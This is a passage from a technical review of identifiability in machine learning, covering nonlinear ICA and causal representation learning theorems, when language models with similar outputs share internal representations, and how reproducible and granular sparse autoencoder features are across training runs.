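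A second environment does not always reveal the rotation. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would be (4 − 4)/2 = 0 and the rotation would remain undetected. An environment that only raises the average size would not reveal it either, because shifting a mean does not change covariances.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) generalised the idea. The factors need only be independent given some *auxiliary variable* u that the learner observes, such as an environment label, a class label or the time. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this into a theorem about VAEs whose prior depends on u. Given u, each of the n factors has a density of the form

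p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u) · exp[Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)].

The functions Q and T stay fixed, the λs change with u, and Z makes the total probability 1. A normal factor whose variance changes has k = 1 and T = z². If its mean changes too, k = 2. Besides some technical conditions, the theorem requires that different factor values never produce the same noise-free observation and that u take at least nk + 1 values. The differences between the λs at the first value of u and those at the other values must also form an invertible matrix, which rules out environments that keep repeating the same change.

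The reason this works is easiest to see without noise, by comparing how probable one image is in each environment. The decoder affects both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels. In the example,

log p(x | second) − log p(x | first) = ⅜ z₁² − log 2.

The left side of the equation depends only on the images, and the right side depends only on size. A third environment in which only brightness varied more would do the same for z₂, bringing the number of environments to three, which is nk + 1. In general, nk comparisons determine the T functions up to a linear map. Further theorems reduce that map to a reordering if k is at least 2, or if k = 1 and T is not steadily rising or falling, as with z². Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that this reduction does not hold for normal factors when only their means change.

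In simulations with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each, their method reached an average correlation above 0.95 between true and recovered sources. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE did not estimate the sources well. But the data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, and the other methods used priors that did not depend on the segment label, so the experiment is better evidence for the theorem than for performance on real data.

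These conditions are hard to meet with real data. Identifying ten factors whose means and variances change requires 21 sufficiently different environments, and the factors must be independent within each one. The published paper claimed that the result also held for discrete observations, which would include words, but the researchers later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that some result of this kind holds.

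Time series offer constraints that are easier to obtain. If two components are independent, the current value of one is also independent of the other's value at any delay. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that these constraints are enough to determine the components when each depends strongly enough on its own past and its distribution is not too close to normal. The components are then unique except for their order and an increasing or decreasing transformation of each.

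### Pairs in which little changes

Two photographs of the same object under different lamps share most of their factors. Such a pair can be written as x = g(z) and x′ = g(z′), where g maps factors to images, zᵢ = z′ᵢ for every factor i in some set S, and the other factors take new values. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) proposes a weakly supervised setting of this kind and proves it identifiable without labels for the factors.

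A counting argument shows why such pairs help. Suppose there are three factors, size, brightness and hue, and a representation with three coordinates that leaves as many coordinates unchanged as there are unchanged factors. When only hue changes, two coordinates stay fixed, and these can depend only on size and brightness. Likewise, when only brightness changes, the two fixed coordinates can depend only on size and hue. Since there are only three coordinates, at least one stays fixed in both cases, and it can depend only on size. The general condition is that for each factor i there are two kinds of pair whose sets of shared factors, S and S′, have only i in common. The rotated coordinates violate the requirement on unchanged coordinates, because enlarging an object changes both of them.

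Someone still has to find the pairs and make sure that few factors change within each. Consecutive video frames may qualify, but two sentences on the same subject usually differ in many ways. Labelling the factors directly can take less work. Locatello found that imprecise labels for between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of the data were enough to train disentangled models and recognise them on seven datasets.

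### Interventions on the factors

Real factors often cause one another, which breaks the assumption of independence. *Causal representation learning* looks for latent variables together with the causal relations between them. Its models write the joint density as a product, p(z) = p(z₁ | causes of z₁) × … × p(z_d | causes of z_d). An intervention on factor i replaces only the i-th term, for example by setting the size of each object at random. (This changes the process that produces the data, whereas interventions elsewhere in interpretability research change a network's activations.)

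The comparison of probabilities still works when one factor influences another. Suppose larger objects tend to be brighter. Intervening on size changes one term of the product, and since size has no causes in this model, the log ratio of the image densities before and after depends on size alone. Intervening on brightness gives a ratio that depends on both factors, because the original term for brightness contains size. With two different interventions on brightness, each setting it without regard to size, the ratio between the two resulting densities no longer contains size. This method therefore needs two interventions on every factor that has causes. Stronger assumptions about the decoder can reduce that number, but two unconnected, normally distributed factors can still be rotated into each other if nobody intervenes on either.

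Biologists can run such experiments because they can switch off one gene at a time in many cells. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) connects nonlinear ICA with the search for causal factors in this kind of data. Nobody can intervene on the writer's mood or the state of the world behind a text that has already been written.

### Several tasks that share factors

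Learning many tasks at once also constrains a network's representation. Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, consider a shared representation h(x) of dimension d from which each task t predicts a number as w_t·h(x). Suppose a second network with representation h′ makes the same predictions. If the rows of W and W′ are the two networks' weight vectors for the same d tasks, then W h(x) = W′h′(x). When the rows of W are linearly independent, W has an inverse, so h(x) = W⁻¹W′h′(x), and a linear map takes h′ to h. That map is invertible if the values of h span all d dimensions.

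The condition is therefore d tasks with linearly independent weights, and adding tasks that combine the old ones does not help. To narrow the remaining ambiguity from a linear map to reordering and rescaling, Chen and colleagues assume that in each task some factors cause the target and others are effects of it, and that these roles change from task to task. The distributions of the factors then vary with the task and the target value, which together act as an auxiliary variable. Their method outperformed more general unsupervised ones on synthetic and molecular data. They report that earlier methods based on sparsity needed more than 100,000 tasks in experiments. Their method needs fewer because it assumes a particular causal structure, with linear relations and normal noise, which a user would have to justify.

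### Language models with the same outputs

Next-token prediction resembles having one task per token (a token is a word or word fragment). At its last layer a language model computes an *embedding* f(x) of the text so far, and it stores an *unembedding* vector g(y) for each token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so for any reference token y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

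If two models of equal dimension always give the same probabilities, the right-hand sides agree for every token. The algebra of the multi-task case then gives f(x) = A f′(x) for an invertible matrix A, if the embeddings and the differences g(y) − g(y₀) each span the whole space. This *diversity condition* is plausible for language models, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Marconato and colleagues also prove a version of this result without the condition, for models whose dimensions may differ. In that version, the linear map connects only the parts of the embeddings that affect the output, and the rest can differ in any way.

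Such a map preserves linearly encoded concepts. If projecting onto w reads a concept from f, then w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x), so projecting onto Aᵀw reads it from f′. Under suitable conditions, either every model with a given output distribution has the linear property or none does, which is the "all or none" of the title. Marconato and colleagues link concepts to questions. Suppose a model tends to continue with "yes" when the question "Is the text written in English?" follows an English text. If the model represents that question linearly, a probe can read the odds of "yes" from the embedding of the text alone.

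Parallel directions also correspond to a pattern in the outputs. In the part of the space that affects the output, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log odds between "easy" and "easiest" are the same multiple of the log odds between "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. Angles don't correspond to such a pattern, because A can turn perpendicular directions into nearly parallel ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to individual neurons.

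These results concern the last layer. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that two models with the same outputs have the same representations up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most c√(2L + L²)Δ. L measures how much the remaining layers stretch or shrink small distances, while c and Δ do not depend on the model. The bound is useful only if L is small, and L is hard to measure in a real network.

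They also compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average distance between matched representations, as a fraction of the width of the representation space, was 0.219 with only reordering of dimensions, 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. ICA, which did not use the matching between the two copies, reached 0.202. Its improvement over reordering was about a quarter of the best rotation's.

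### Nearly the same outputs

Separate training runs never produce exactly the same distribution. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with a tiny difference in outputs can have a large difference in their internal representations, so the linear theorem is of little use for comparing separate runs. They measured the difference in outputs by KL divergence, which training on the usual next-token loss reduces.

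Their construction starts with a model whose embeddings form clusters, one around the unembedding of each label. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, so labels that are neighbours in the first are far apart in the second. Lengthening all the unembeddings makes both models more confident, until each gives nearly all the probability to the same top label and the order of the other labels hardly affects the KL divergence between the models. As the length went from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which is 1 when one representation is a linear map of the other, stayed at about 0.001 throughout.

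Two image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings also learned different representations, despite test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other placed them between cars and horses, and the similarity between their representations was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two networks' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence above 1. In synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the constructed models may not be representative of large ones.

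The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), replaces KL divergence with the average squared difference between the models' logits. These are the scores f(x)·g(y) before they are converted into probabilities, centred so that they sum to zero. If this difference is small enough, the embeddings must be close to a linear map of each other. KL divergence also gives a guarantee when every label has probability at least τ, but the divergence must first be multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

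The difference matters when a small student network learns to copy a teacher network. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on pictures of birds to encode the species and an attribute such as crest colour, then trained students only on the teachers' species outputs.

| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Linear similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
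| Student matching probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits (absolute difference) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing among the 33 attributes would score 0.03, so the KL students lost the attribute almost completely, even though they named the species slightly better than their teachers. The probabilities of unlikely species evidently carried most of the information about the attribute. Nobody has repeated the experiment with language models, where the scores of unlikely tokens may be mostly noise that a student would do better to ignore. Other researchers have also found linear similarity between networks trained on the ordinary loss, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest the early phase of training may be one cause.

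### Identifying one concept instead of every factor

Recovering every factor behind a body of text is hardly realistic, and some proofs cover only particular concepts. Nielsen and colleagues call a concept *linearly encoded* if a linear map of the embedding, followed by the usual conversion into probabilities, gives the concept's probabilities exactly. The definition draws partly on *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024) by Rajendran and colleagues. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if one model linearly encodes a concept, the best linear probe on a second model has an error of at most ½c²D, where D is the average squared logit difference and c is larger for concepts that depend on small differences in logits. The proof doesn't require a list of factors or assume that the concept causes anything.

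Comparing environments can also single out one concept. Suppose two collections of text differ only in how often they express positive or negative sentiment, so that texts with any given sentiment are alike in both. The ratio of a text's probabilities in the two collections then depends only on its sentiment, regardless of how many other factors there are or how the text combines them. If the ratio rises steadily with sentiment, it identifies sentiment up to a change of scale. This requires only two collections, whereas recovering all the factors might require thousands. However, it is hard to find collections that differ only in sentiment. Positive and negative film reviews, for example, may also differ in length and genre, and the ratio would then mix sentiment with both.

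## Reproducibility: whether a second training run finds the same concepts

Identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data and training that reaches the lowest possible loss. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) meets neither condition, so researchers test reproducibility by training several SAEs on the same activation vectors from one trained network, changing only the random seed.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define what it would take for two such runs to agree. Let D and D′ be the two dictionaries. Let z(x) and z′(x) be the *codes*, meaning the lists of strengths that the two SAEs assign to an activation vector x. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering Π of the features, with changes of sign allowed, gives

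‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖z(x) − Πz′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every x, where both tolerances are small. The first condition makes the dictionary stable: both runs learn the same directions. The second makes the codes stable: the same features fire on the same inputs, at about the same strength. Most experiments have measured only the first. But anyone who labels a feature "legal citations" and then counts how often it fires is relying on the second as well.

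### Matching the features of two runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,041 in another. Researchers compare feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest way to match features is to pair each one with its nearest neighbour in the other run. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The two methods can disagree. Suppose one run has only two features, a₁ and a₂, which are similar, while the other has only b₁, which resembles both, and b₂, which resembles neither. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, but the Hungarian algorithm has to pair one of them with b₂.

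| Cosine similarity | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, so the second run seems to contain every feature from the first. The Hungarian algorithm can use b₁ only once. It pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ because this gives a higher total than the reverse pairing (0.95 against 0.85). This leaves a₂ with an unrelated partner and only half the features with a real counterpart. Such cases are rare in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of matched features from the two methods overlapped by 97.8 per cent.

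The threshold matters more. Researchers usually count two features as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of up to 46 degrees. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would be about 0.14, so 0.7 is far above chance. But it is still fairly loose, because at 0.7 only 49 per cent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Raising the threshold lowers the share of stable features in every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, although the ranking of the types stays the same.

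Some evidence suggests that the usual threshold picks out real counterparts. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model describe each feature in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared firing patterns instead. Across tokens, the firing strengths of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. These features were therefore not passing the threshold merely because they were close to some neighbour.

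Song and colleagues prefer to report the average similarity over all matched pairs. After choosing each SAE's settings to maximise consistency, they reached 0.80 on the small language model Pythia-160M and concluded that high consistency is attainable. This result is closer than it looks to the less optimistic counts of shared features in other papers. Lim and colleagues also found an average best match of 0.80 on the same network, and 67 per cent of features reappeared in both of two other runs. An average of 0.80 is therefore compatible with a third of the dictionary not reappearing reliably.

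### How many features come back

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose (2025), started most of this work. They trained two Top-k SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if its match in the other SAE was the same whether they compared encoder or decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

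Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, making nine in total, and found that about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent chance of appearing in another run, 42 per cent based on the first result, only about 1 per cent (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. So features must differ a great deal in how likely they are to recur.

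Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappears across training runs. They trained 96 Top-k SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in a chosen run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent.

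Their figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because they compare only decoder directions. Their comparison on GPT-2 shows that the design of the SAE also makes a large difference. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
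| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Hierarchical Top-k | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Hierarchical Top-k trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k, the number of features allowed to be active at once. Lim and colleagues found that the older ReLU design has almost no unstable features but reconstructs less well. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than Top-k at equal sparsity. Both groups found that raising k makes Top-k dictionaries less stable. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found 64 per cent of features stable at k = 64 but only 3.4 per cent at k = 256. At k = 256, 69 per cent of the features hardly ever fired, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

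Longer training helps up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, perhaps partly because they split features into narrower ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

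All three groups presented the data to every run in the same order. As Lim and colleagues point out, this makes features easier to match, so the figures for fully independent runs are probably lower.

### What the unstable features respond to

Features that fire often are more likely to recur. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. But frequency is a weak predictor, and Lim and colleagues found that *crowding*, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, is a better one. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one has the higher crowding 82 per cent of the time and the higher frequency 61 per cent of the time. They had expected stable features to be less crowded, because an isolated direction should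 be easy to find again, while directions in a crowded region could rotate between runs. They suggest that crowded regions may hold the network's most important concepts, which every run has to represent.

Gerasimov and colleagues also looked at what the features mean. According to automatically written descriptions, typical unstable features respond to words starting with "Tor" or "Div", while typical stable ones respond to "so as to" and similar constructions, reflexive pronouns or expressions of uncertainty. The word "substring" occurs in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. The difference is regular enough that GPT-5, given only the descriptions and some labelled examples, correctly classified 88 of 100 new features as stable or unstable.

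Unstable features can still be interpretable. One feature that Paulo and Belrose found in a single run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well when it would fire. Its nearest partner in the second run responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would not have learned that the network's activations distinguish such citations.

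To test how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted each group separately from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than compensates for unstable features firing less often (on about 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent). Deleting the unstable features still lowered explained variance only slightly and did little harm to next-word prediction, while deleting the stable ones had a much larger effect on both. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so deleting a feature that fires once in a hundred thousand words might barely change them, even if that feature is essential when it fires.

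### Different axes in the same subspace

When a feature fails to reappear, the second SAE may have missed that part of activation space, or it may have covered the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested which of these explains the unstable features. They computed the r perpendicular axes that best capture one run's unstable directions, then measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable directions lies along those axes. The share was nearly as high as for the first run's own directions, so the unstable features of both runs span largely the same subspace even though the individual directions differ.

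They built an artificial example to show how this can happen. They placed 80 features pointing in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The SAE features that covered the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25 and were poor matches for the 20 true directions. Many sets of directions within the plane reconstruct the data about equally well, as with the rotations of size and brightness.

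How much the result explains in a real network is less certain. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the unstable features of GPT-2 effectively occupy 59 to 65 per cent of its 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, while the stable ones occupy about 80 per cent. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59 per cent of the squared length of an average direction, so knowing that a feature lies in the reproducible subspace narrows down its direction only a little. The researchers regard rotation within a subspace as one demonstrated mechanism, and do not attribute every unstable feature to it.

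### The same dictionary with different codes

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary would leave a problem. Take four unit directions in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.894, 0.447), d₄ = (0.447, 0.894).

The activation vector (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 0.745 d₃ + 0.745 d₄. Each code uses two features with positive strengths and reconstructs the vector exactly, so two SAEs could share this dictionary and still represent this vector with entirely different features. Nelson and colleagues generalise the example by proving that, for every sparsity level k of at least 2, there is a dictionary for which any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. The theorem does not show that this happens in every dictionary.

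Song and colleagues apply a classical theorem to show that an SAE's dictionary and codes are unique, except for order and scale, if no two different codes with k active features give the same vector, reconstruction is exact, and the data are sufficiently varied. Two training runs that met these conditions would therefore find the same features. The proof needs 940,800 examples even for a toy dictionary of 16 features with three active, though in practice a Top-k SAE came close to the true dictionary with 50,000. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their inputs exactly, so they don't fully meet the theorem's conditions.

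The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) builds in a margin for error. It requires that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every z with few nonzero entries.

The property requires the features in any small group to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose two codes z and z′, with k active features each, give the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. If the property holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, the left-hand inequality implies that the difference is zero, so the codes are identical. In the example above, the difference is (1, 1, −0.745, −0.745). Its squared length is 3.11, but D maps it to zero, so the property fails.

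Nobody can check this condition for a realistic dictionary, because with 4,096 features and 40 active, the number of possible combinations has 97 digits. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, *approximate* RIP, which requires the inequality only for combinations that the data produce, meaning the features active on one input together with those active on another. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this condition and reconstruct well, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof also requires that the active features vary enough, both in their strengths and in which ones occur together. While formalising the proofs in the proof checker Lean, they found that their first version of the requirement on strengths was too weak, and corrected it.

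They turned the relaxed condition into a penalty. The penalty for a set S of features is the sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of different features in S, counting each pair twice, divided by the size of S. Training then pushes apart directions that are likely to be active together. Their identifiable SAE (iSAE) combines this penalty with a version of Top-k that allows negative strengths, so one feature can represent two opposite directions. Another variant computes the code in five steps instead of one. On synthetic data, this variant raised the overlap between the active features of two runs from 0.11 to nearly 1. After features are matched across the runs, the overlap is the number active in both divided by the number active in either. The results on Pythia-160M were more mixed.

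| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Top-k with negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same with the penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Two ordinary Top-k SAEs agree on about 23 of the 40 features active per input (an overlap of 0.398), even though their dictionaries have an average similarity of 0.81. The iSAE raises this to about 28, with slightly worse reconstruction. But allowing negative strengths without the penalty gives about 31, so the penalty, which is the part of the design that comes from the theory, made the codes less stable on this network. On the image model DINOv2, however, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real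 activations often fails to find the good solutions that their theorem describes.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere, including far from any real activation vector. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres, but allows a small deviation. On DINOv2, the average similarity between dictionaries from different runs rose from 0.54 for a Top-k SAE to 0.93, and explained variance was almost unchanged at 89 per cent.

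Three limitations make this gain slightly less convincing. In the published pseudocode, training starts each dictionary at the cluster centres instead of at random directions, so runs that use the same centres also share a starting point. The dictionary's coherence, the highest similarity between any two of its features, rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If two features that similar are ever active together, the RIP nearly fails and the split of strength between them becomes almost arbitrary. The method may therefore stabilise the dictionary but leave the codes undetermined. Finally, the evidence comes from image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with archetypal SAEs on text.

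*Weight regularisation* adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried it with Top-k SAEs on Pythia-70M. Under the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose, the proportion of live features that two runs shared rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, about 90 per cent of the features died. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this reduction in size, but they did not compare the result with an ordinary SAE that was small from the start. The reduction may not explain all of the benefit, since the estimated number of shared features also rose, from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to roughly 600 (35 per cent of 1,699).

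Their baseline was also unusually unstable. Even when they compared decoder directions alone, fewer than 10 per cent of its features had a match, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64 per cent of features stable on the same layer of the same network, with a dictionary half the size. The penalty may be repairing a poor training setup. Jedryszek and Crook report that it also raised the success rate of steering from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. The 13.0 per cent figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers it to 8 per cent.

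The remaining approach keeps the training method and combines several runs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) averages the reconstructions of SAEs with different starting weights, which evens out their errors but keeps every feature, stable or not. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features of several SAEs, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 that recur most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary. It has few unstable features and reconstructs about as well as an ordinary SAE. On standard tests it does slightly better at matching known concepts and slightly worse at removing a concept without side effects. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, although a modest number is enough.

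Pooling currently looks like the best of these options for language models because it loses the least reconstruction accuracy. However, it discards features that only one run found, and the feature for Supreme Court citations would probably be among the first lost. Some of the discarded features seem to be useful, because some of the selected features drifted towards less recurrent directions during the brief training at the end.

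### Whether unstable features are unreal

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. One could go further and argue that SAE features are not the network's own concepts, because two SAEs trained on the same network find different features. This argument assumes that the two SAEs would find the same features if those features were the network's own concepts.

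Two SAEs can find different concepts and both be correct, because each may find only some of the real ones. The first premise overlooks this by assuming that an SAE which finds real concepts finds all of them and nothing else. Nelson and colleagues come close to this assumption when they write that two SAEs with different candidate mechanisms "surely cannot both be correct". Song and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. With 80 dictionary entries for 800 features, the average similarity between runs was only 0.60, because no run could represent all the features. With 160 entries for 80 features, the SAE recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77, because different runs filled the spare entries differently. An unstable dictionary can thus contain nearly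 every real concept, and nobody knows the right dictionary size for a real language model.

The second premise is true of only part of the dictionary. About half of the features in the main GPT-2 experiment recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and the matched features that Lim and colleagues examined fired on the same words. Seed dependence is no reason to doubt these recurring features. Most of this stability disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the method alone does not explain it.

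The subspace result is the main reason not to dismiss the features that almost never recur. If two runs produce different axes for the same subspace, they divide it up differently, but both still describe something in the network. However, a researcher who finds one of these features in a single run has no good reason to say that the network uses that particular direction. It would also be hasty to say that the network has no particular directions there. In the artificial example, the 20 directions in the plane were real by construction, and the SAEs failed to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by analysing what the SAEs had left unexplained, although they had to know how many there were.

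As with disentangled dimensions, stability does not prove that a feature is real, and some of the remedies may work partly by narrowing the choice of answers. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the stability of features in a protein model with how well they match known biology. For each annotated concept in each layer, it takes the best-matching feature. Across all these features, the correlation between stability and match quality was 0.51, but within a single type of concept it was only 0.09 to 0.19. Stability was therefore a much better guide to which types of concept the SAEs had captured well than to which individual features to trust. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds but still present an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition.

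## Granularity: whether concepts have a smallest unit

The seed experiments kept the dictionary size fixed, but changing it changes which concepts an SAE finds. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. If a network's representation is built from smallest units, features should stop dividing once the dictionary is large enough to reach those units. Otherwise, the level of detail depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

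### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* occurs when a broad feature in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into one feature for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for text that encodes ASCII characters. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a similar split in the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". This does little harm, because anyone who wants to detect both kinds of token can use the two features together.

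*Feature absorption*, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on certain inputs, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues traced the earlier example of "short". One feature in Gemma-2-2B detects words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect). It doesn't fire on "short", but a feature for that word does. The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for initial S, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the general feature, so it supplies about as much of the S direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, zeroing it had little effect.

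The sparsity penalty explains this. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the word "short" has strength 1 on both. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature of length 1 pointing along p + c rebuilds the same vector with strength √2, so it adds only about 1.41, but the general feature must then stay off to avoid counting S twice. In a toy network with four true features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only in the presence of another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Someone using a feature to detect deception could therefore miss the absorbed cases without any warning.

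### Canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Differences between seeds already count against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

To test whether a smaller sparse autoencoder (SAE) was complete, researchers added features to it one at a time from a larger SAE. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicated it. In GPT-2, the features that helped were mostly those whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 of these relative to one with 768. One responded to the phrase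 "make sure", and its closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some concepts entirely and described others coarsely.

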